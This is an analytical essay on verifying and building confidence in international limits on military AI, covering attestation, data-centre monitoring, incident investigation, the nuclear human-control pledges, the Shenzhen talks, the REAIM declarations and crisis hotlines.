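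Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine this method in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND research institute. They think signed certificates could eventually show how a developer trained a model and which model produced a given output. But the security has to withstand a government that owns the chip and can take it apart in a laboratory. Intel reported 55 weaknesses discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant features. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million AI chips would cost about $120 billion.

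Attestation also provides no information about a second chip that the army has not declared. The reports would reveal how often the army updates its models, though not necessarily what the models contain.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that similar devices might one day work on military drones. If a device only reported what a drone was running, the army could stop the reports at any moment and break the rule. The arrangement might still hold if both sides wanted it to and each could respond in kind. A device that blocked forbidden software would give more assurance, but few commanders would want weapons that a treaty device could disable in battle.

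Inspectors who know which model is running still do not know what it will do, which Fujimoto and Benz consider impossible to verify at present. This is a serious problem for a rule about how an AI adviser behaves in a crisis. It matters less for a rule on human approval, because inspectors then need to know whether the model can fire a weapon, whatever it recommends.

### Monitoring data centres

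Baker and colleagues mainly consider AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Owners would declare their data centres and each large job. Inspectors would check that the declarations were true, that the declared work followed the rules, and that nobody was using many chips for undeclared work.

Devices on the cables between chips could sample the data the chips exchange, and power meters could show whether the chips were working harder than the declared jobs required. Inspectors could also rerun randomly chosen parts of a job on a separate computer that both governments guarded. To look for hidden data centres, they could track chips from manufacture to destruction.

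A government could try to fake its data, acquire unrecorded chips or split a computing job across many small sites. It would choose whichever method inspectors were least likely to detect, so excellent power meters would not make up for poor records of where the chips went.

Monitoring would also expose commercial and military secrets. Daley points out that even brief compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and hiring records. Better analysis might later extract more from the same reports. He therefore wants the inspected party to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed.

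These methods would reveal little about a small model on a drone. Suppose a contractor can train vehicle-recognition software on eight chips in two days, which is 16 chip-days. Running 2,000 chips for 60 days, near the lower end of what Baker and colleagues consider, would use 120,000 chip-days, 7,500 times as much. If inspectors could account for only 95 per cent of the work in a data centre with 100,000 chips, the other 5 per cent of its capacity could train about 300 such models a day.

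Large data centres matter most for military systems built on the biggest general-purpose models. Training such a model takes a great many chips, and this has to happen before a headquarters can use it to plan operations. Running it may also take a great many if thousands of officers use it at once, or if agents continuously search the intelligence from a whole region. Baker and colleagues mention large-scale cyberattacks and disinformation as other uses that could stay out of public view.

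Running a model for a single headquarters takes far less computing power than training one. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fit on 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Monitoring might therefore reveal that an army was training a new planning model, but not that a general had started approving the model's plans without reading them.

Fujimoto and Benz suspect that computing power predicts risk better in military AI than in AI generally, and they want researchers to test this. Their suspicion seems plausible for planning systems but much less so for drones.

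### Satellites, spies and insiders

Satellites can detect large data centres, shipyards and some weapons tests without the permission of the government being monitored. Satellite images cannot show which software a drone carries, and Baker and colleagues treat satellites only as a supplement because a government might hide a data centre underground or under water. Intelligence agencies can also intercept messages and recruit informants. But a government often cannot publish what it learns without exposing its source, so other countries may have to accept its claims without seeing the evidence.

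Gubrud and Altmann argue that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which would be hard to conceal. An unconfirmed report from Ukraine gives some reason to doubt this. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Ukrainian forces tested drones near Chasiv Yar that killed Russian soldiers without any human oversight. The test reportedly took place around mid-2024 but became public only on 10 June 2026. However, foreign intelligence agencies may have known earlier, and one battlefield test is much smaller than a programme to equip an army.

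Insiders can reveal things that satellites cannot detect, such as an order to approve every name on a list. Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between staff and inspectors. Staff could also see some of their employer's declarations, so that they would recognise a lie. Even staff who did not mean to reveal anything might contradict one another in routine interviews.

Relying on staff to report violations works best for large projects. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If 300 people knew of a violation and each had an independent one in 200 chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 78 per cent. If only five technicians knew that an army had changed its drones' software, the chance would be about 2.5 per cent. A government could lower the chance further by choosing loyal staff and watching them,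 and soldiers may face severe punishment for talking. The method also exposes secrets unrelated to the treaty unless the parties agree on what staff may discuss.

### Investigating an attack afterwards

Kallenborn thinks verification should focus on what weapons do in battle, because autonomous weapons are so easy to build that inspectors couldn't control their production. Armies lose drones in huge numbers, and investigators can collect the wreckage. They might recover flight logs, images and software, or find that a drone had no means of receiving an operator's commands. The lack of a receiver would be strong evidence against remote control, though a missile that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need one either.

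A drone's behaviour can also provide clues about whether a person is controlling it. If it turns towards a target a tenth of a second after the target appears, a person could hardly have made the choice. Altmann adds that a swarm may split into more independent groups than any plausible number of operators could control. Neither clue is conclusive, because software can react just as fast when following a vehicle that a pilot selected, and hundreds of drones can fly routes programmed in advance.

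An army can thwart investigators by encrypting its drones' data, making the drones destroy themselves, or denying access to the site. Investigators who recover a drone may learn about its sensors and suppliers, but so could an enemy who picked it up.

An investigation may not settle whether a weapon attacked autonomously, as the dispute over the Kargu-2 drones in Libya shows. A Turkish official denied that the drones had attacked autonomously but acknowledged that Turkish systems could have the technology. Records of the operators' commands, if any existed, might have resolved the matter. Verification therefore needs both sealed records and battlefield investigations, because investigators can find attacks missing from the records, and the records can show what an operator did.

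### What already works

Most of these methods combine familiar techniques with parts that nobody has shown to work against a determined government.

| Method | Already in use | Not yet demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed attack records | Armies routinely record remotely controlled attacks, and hashing is everyday software | Glass boxes that survive combat and resist tampering by their owner |
| Weapon inspection | Inspectors have counted warheads and visited chemical factories | Checking a drone's firing system without exposing the rest |
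| Hardware attestation | The UK AI Security Institute has used existing features in a pilot of confidential safety tests | Security against a state that owns the chips, and any use on weapons |
| Data-centre monitoring | Data centres already have security cameras | Detecting a large undeclared job from power or network data |
| Satellites and intelligence | Governments have monitored missile forces this way for decades | Reliable detection of a change in drone software |
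| Whistleblowers | Officers' accounts supplied much of what outsiders know about Lavender | A protected channel from soldiers to foreign inspectors |
| Incident investigation | Specialists trace the components of recovered drones | Reliably establishing whether a person chose the target |

### Matching checks to rules

The best check depends on what a rule forbids. The table covers five rules that governments might adopt.

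| Rule | Best available check | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| No AI decision on nuclear use | Intelligence and insiders | AI could shape the warning or the options a leader sees |
| No targeting of people by autonomous weapons | Investigation of attack sites and wreckage, with tests of sample weapons against dummies | The army could change the software after the test |
| Human approval of each attack | Sealed attack records, with challenges based on outside evidence | Hidden attacks, jammed links and careless approvals |
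| Limits on area and duration | Measurements of battery or fuel capacity, with sealed mission orders and flight logs | The army could fit a larger battery or fly unregistered weapons |
| National review before fielding | A dated hash of the review and test results, which cleared inspectors can examine later | The review may be poor, or cover different software |

The nuclear rule is simple, but compliance is very hard to verify because no nuclear power is likely to show a rival how it transmits launch orders. A government might also keep the rule formally while relying on AI for nearly everything before the final order. Fujimoto and Benz note that a Pentagon plan to link its forces using AI includes nuclear command and communications. They also recall the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 correctly dismissed a computer warning of five American missiles. A leader who had only an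 AI system's assessment of such a warning would formally make the decision, but might have no independent reason to doubt the assessment.

Limits on how long a weapon may search are easier to check than most rules because a physical property, such as battery life, can impose the same limit. A munition whose battery lasts 20 minutes cannot search for longer, whatever its software does. But at 120 kilometres an hour it could reach targets 40 kilometres away in that time, so a limit on area would still need navigation software or flight logs.

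A dated hash of a national review report could prove that the report existed before an army fielded the weapon and that nobody rewrote it after an accident. Inspectors could also compare the software the lawyers reviewed with the version in the field. Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* points out that contractors' early design choices affect whether such reviews are feasible, for example by determining whether anyone can audit the data from simulations and test flights. Argüello's *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (2026) recommends that governments keep inventories of their military models, updates and suppliers. Reviewers could use an inventory for comparison, but foreign inspectors could not tell from it whether it was complete.

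### Whether the methods are good enough

Some researchers are optimistic about verification, though they do not claim that any one method would catch every violation. Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that attack records, regular inspections and national intelligence would together make cheating too risky to be worth the uncertain military benefit. Altmann expects the records to cost very little compared with the weapons, and sees a lack of political will as the main obstacle. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful about checking large data centres. They found plausible answers to every problem they identified, but stress that many of the technologies still need development and testing.

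Sceptics of verification currently have the stronger case on small weapons. Combining several weak checks makes detection more likely only if they can detect the same violation, and data-centre monitoring can't detect a technician updating drones with a laptop. An army that expected war within a month might not care whether investigators proved a violation a year later. Daley adds that governments may respond to better monitoring by hiding more, because the same tools help rivals spy.

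Trials could test some of these claims before any government signed a treaty. Altmann proposes starting with simulations and then testing hardware with governments, as Britain and Norway did when they practised verifying the dismantling of nuclear warheads. In one possible trial, a neutral team would stage 1,000 drone attacks in an exercise, some under heavy jamming. It would secretly leave 50 without records and let software choose the targets in another 50. Inspectors would try to find the violations, while a separate team tried to work out the army's tactics from the hashes and times. If the inspectors found most violations and rarely accused an honest unit, and the hashes and times revealed little about tactics, the optimists' case would be much stronger. If the inspectors could not tell equipment failures from cheating, the sceptics would be right about the records.

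Other trials could be simpler. Engineers could try to convert munitions with separate arming circuits as fast as possible, to measure how much warning the circuits provide. Investigators could try to tell, from the wreckage alone, which drones a person had controlled. A company could try to hide a large training run in its own data centre while inspectors monitored the centre's network and power use.

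Scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the nuclear test-ban treaty. Daley considers that far too slow for AI and suggests short rounds of tests, which could begin with national or unofficial exercises. Allies could run the drone trial first, but they would have little reason to cheat one another. To test whether the methods work between enemies, the organisers would have to give the team playing the cheat enough money, time and expertise to make a serious attempt at cheating.

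## What commitments without verification achieve

Reliable inspections of military AI are years away at best, but governments have already made several promises about it that nobody can check. The most widely accepted is that a human must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

### The promise on nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement in every action critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. China accepted a narrower version in November 2024, when President Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima. The White House announced that both leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* adds that the official Chinese summary echoed this. China had never made such a statement before,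 according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

In October 2024, President Biden issued a memorandum that prohibited using AI to get around the procedures for launching nuclear weapons, GZERO Media reported. President Trump replaced it in June 2026. The annual defence act of December 2024 is harder to undo because only Congress can repeal it. The act says it is US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. But a statement of policy gives a court little to enforce.

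Russia took longer. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in 2024 that the United States had urged all five recognised nuclear powers to make this commitment, but that talks never began because of the conflict over Ukraine. In spring 2026 Russia reported to the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that it "ensures decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons". Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a commentary on the report, describes this as apparently the first Russian statement of its kind.

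All five powers have therefore made some version of the promise, but never jointly. They were less willing to let other countries write the rule. Strategic Simplicity notes that the UN General Assembly passed a Mexican resolution on the subject in 2025 despite opposition from the nuclear powers.

### The Shenzhen talks

A joint promise by China, Russia and the United States seemed possible when their leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Diário de Notícias' *China, EUA e Rússia negoceiam acordo sobre uso de IA*, relaying the South China Morning Post, reported beforehand that the three governments were discussing a commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Russia was more cautious than China about formal limits because they could restrict its freedom of action, according to Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*.

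The four points of the declaration by Trump, Xi and Putin on 19 November were UN reform, fuel supplies, immunity for state officials, and nuclear risks (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). The leaders repeated the old formula that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Greek news site Newsbomb pointed out when it published the text that they did not mention AI. Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

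Trump and Xi also discussed military AI. The main account comes from the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who spoke to CNBC the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving two versions of what they agreed. In one version, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

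Taken literally, the broader version would rule out the hunting munition, which picks a vehicle by itself. The narrower version would allow both the munition and the brigade's drone swarm, because a commander launches them. It would rule out almost nothing that armies do today, since generals do not let software start major operations.

Neither version appears in a written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that "AI remains under human control". He may have meant military AI, civilian uses such as chatbots, or both. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would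 monitor compliance. The two governments would need to agree on what they promised before compliance could be monitored.

### What a human decision leaves to software

The nuclear commitments are clearer, but they differ on everything before and after the decision. The table applies their wording to four possible uses of AI.

| Use of AI | 2022 statement | Biden and Xi, 2024 | US defence act |
|---|---|---|---|
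| Software launches a missile without an order from anyone | Ruled out | Ruled out | Contrary to policy |
| Software carries out a president's launch order without human crews | Ruled out | Arguably allowed | Contrary to policy |
| Software alone judges whether a radar signal is an attack | Ruled out if the judgement is critical to the decision | Allowed | Unclear |
| Software drafts options, and advisers review them | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

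Early warning is probably the most dangerous gap. Suppose software never misses a missile attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, about 99 out of 100 alarms will be false. A president who knows only that the system is right 99.99 per cent of the time might conclude from an alarm that an attack is almost certainly under way. The president would still make the decision, so all the governments involved would have kept the promise that Biden and Xi made.

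Keeping AI out of early warning altogether could make matters worse, because good software might identify a false alarm sooner and give the president more time. A more useful rule would keep evidence from different sensors independent. The United States has long confirmed warnings with two kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground radar. If one model combined both into a single score, officers could lose that separate check even if humans stayed in the process.

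The timing of the decision is also unclear. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders. Most public accounts describe duty officers taking the last step. If a government automated that step, it could still claim that a human had made the decision earlier, by switching the system on.

Even the clear part of the promise may have changed very little, because leaders have strong reasons to keep control of nuclear weapons and would probably do so without promising anything. The main benefit so far may be that American and Chinese officials have found a sentence on military AI that both governments are willing to repeat.

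### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Two sets of voluntary texts cover military AI more broadly. The first is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 at a summit in The Hague on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The second comes from the REAIM summits themselves. The Hague summit, organised by the Netherlands and South Korea, produced one document, and later summits in Seoul and A Coruña, Spain, produced two more.

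| Text | On human responsibility | Support |
|---|---|---|
| US Political Declaration, final version of November 2023 | Use AI within a responsible human chain of command, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and train people to resist automation bias | 58 countries by late 2024, without China or Russia |
| The Hague, 2023 | Keep human oversight, taking account of people's limited time and capacity | About 60 countries, including the United States and China |
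| Seoul, 2024 | Keep humans responsible, and involved in decisions on the use of force | About 60 countries, including the United States but not China |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, and encourage clear chains of command | 35 of 85 countries attending, without the United States or China |

None of these texts is binding or requires a person to approve each attack. They differ on nuclear weapons. The February 2023 draft of the American declaration repeated the 2022 promise, but the United States dropped it from the final version. The Seoul text restored the promise, including the word "informing". China declined to endorse that text in September 2024, two months before it accepted the narrower wording in Lima.

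Support fell sharply at Coruña. The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, a Reuters report, attributes some of the hesitation to tension between the United States and its European allies. Yasmin Afina of the UN's disarmament research institute, who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The declaration contained 20 principles, and signatories were to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". Afina also found in consultations before the summit that many governments prefer to discuss the subject at the UN, so a government that did not sign may still accept the principles.

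The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments at the summit faced a prisoner's dilemma. Each might be safer if all showed restraint, but none wants to hold back while its rivals press ahead. A declaration cannot solve that problem if rivals do not believe one another, but it could still be useful in other ways.

### As a model for national rules

A country buying its first military AI could copy the list of tests, legal reviews and training from an international declaration instead of writing its own. Its lawyers could also cite the declaration if generals objected to the delay these steps cause.

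Regional discussions may have led some countries to write or apply national policies on military AI. Afina reports that governments in every region described progress since 2024 on national AI strategies and defence policies, which she sees as evidence that the discussions helped prompt it. However, the governments were describing their own progress, and her institute ran the discussions with funding from two of the summit hosts. Armies were also buying much more AI in those years, so many would have needed new policies anyway.

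The leading endorsers mostly based the commitments on their existing national policies, and were asking other countries to adopt practices they already had. The Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, a month before the United States launched its declaration, and Britain had published its own policy in 2022.

There appears to be no public evidence that any endorser cancelled a weapon, tightened its approvals or changed how officers check targets because of one of these texts. Armies rarely explain such decisions, so some changes may have gone unnoticed. But after more than three years, supporters of declarations should be able to name at least one such change.

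### As a cost to reputation

A government that breaks a public promise may lose the trust of its allies or face embarrassing questions in parliament. These consequences deter a government only if outsiders can find out about the breach and show that it was one, and both are difficult with military AI. If an officer spends eight seconds approving each of 300 targets, the government can still truthfully say that a human was responsible for every strike.

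The threat also works best on governments that care what their critics think. In Shenzhen, the three leaders agreed that the International Criminal Court, which has an outstanding warrant for Putin's arrest, should not abuse its jurisdiction. The United States has suffered no obvious consequences for refusing to sign at A Coruña, about 17 months after it endorsed the Seoul text. Reputation may matter more to a middle-sized country that wants to buy weapons from its allies or operate alongside them.

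### As a basis for warnings and hotlines

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as notifying a rival of a missile test, that reduce suspicion without proving that anyone is keeping an agreement. They are the most practical argument for unverified commitments, because a government can benefit from them without trusting its rival.

Suppose a software fault sends a Chinese uncrewed boat towards an American destroyer. The destroyer's captain has a few minutes to decide whether this is an attack. If a Chinese officer calls to say that the boat is out of control and that the Americans may disable it, the captain can partly check this by watching whether other boats follow, without anyone having to inspect the software.

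The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Argüello argues that such channels need named contacts, agreed procedures and expected response times. She also recommends joint exercises and a way to distinguish an accident from a malfunction or a deliberate act. These details matter more than the announcement. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

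A better precedent is the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea. It had no inspectors, but the two navies reported incidents to each other and met every year to discuss them. Many naval officers credit the agreement with making such encounters less dangerous. But each navy could see how the other's ships behaved and had its own interest in avoiding a collision. Rivals could write similar rules for how far uncrewed boats must stay from crewed ships, because radar can measure the distance whether or not a human is steering.

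Russia might accept measures of this kind. Strategic Simplicity reports that Russia rejects new risk-reduction work among the nuclear powers as a group, but intends to keep its existing notifications and communication lines. A government could also lie over a hotline by calling a deliberate probe a malfunction. That excuse would become less convincing each time, especially if it kept being used for the same model of boat near the same naval base.

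### As a step to a treaty, or a substitute for one

Voluntary promises have sometimes come before law. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union each declared that it did not intend to put nuclear weapons in orbit. The General Assembly welcomed these declarations and called on all countries to do the same. In 1967 the Outer Space Treaty made the ban binding, although neither government could inspect the other's satellites in orbit.

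This example is encouraging, but the commitment did not demand much, because weapons in orbit offered little advantage over ordinary missiles. The Soviet Union also got around the wording by deploying a missile that could enter orbit but would come down before completing a full circuit, and the United States did not treat this as a violation. A promise to keep a human "involved" in major operations would leave a government far more room for interpretation.

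The United States gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it to, and destroyed its stocks. This helped make the 1972 convention possible but did not stop the secret Soviet programme. A voluntary commitment can therefore change one country's behaviour and help bring about a treaty without restraining the rival it was meant to influence.

Critics worry that declarations on military AI will not lead even that far. A government can endorse a text that permits everything it plans to do, then cite its endorsement as proof of responsibility when others ask for a treaty. The American proposal for five more years of work on a non-binding instrument gives the critics some grounds for suspicion. In *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, Pearson asks whether such agreements have any effect in practice when the most powerful countries openly sideline them.

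The refusals at A Coruña complicate this criticism. If signing had no drawbacks and made a government look responsible, China and the United States would probably have signed. Afina's explanation suggests that concrete wording has some drawback for governments, even without inspectors. But the Trump administration may dislike international texts on AI whatever they contain. If only vague declarations attract the major military powers, supporters may have to choose between a text with concrete commitments and one that those powers will sign.

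### What evidence would decide

Researchers could start with the information that signatories at A Coruña agreed to share. Suppose 21 of the 35 signatories (60 per cent) had by 2029 published an account of who oversees their military AI, compared with 10 of the 50 countries (20 per cent) that attended but did not sign. This would not prove that signing led countries to publish, because governments that already planned to publish may have been more willing to sign. Researchers would also need to know when each country began its policy and whether officials cited the declaration while writing it.

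A published policy is weak evidence of what happens in a targeting centre. The evidence would be stronger if an army gave up something it wanted, for example by delaying a weapon until its operators were better trained, and internal documents showed that a declaration its country had endorsed was one reason. Auditors could also compare how often officers missed planted false targets before and after their country endorsed a declaration.

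Evidence on hotlines would be easier to collect. Each of the two armed forces could place unannounced test calls at night and record how long the other took to reach someone with authority. A real incident would be a better test, particularly if a commander held fire because of a call and later evidence confirmed that the caller had told the truth.

Budget records might be better evidence than speeches of whether the nuclear promise has had any effect. It would have had one if a government had planned to replace the officers who check its missile warnings, then paid to keep them because of its commitment. Most such records will stay secret for decades, so outsiders may learn too late whether this promise, the most widely accepted rule on military AI, made a difference.
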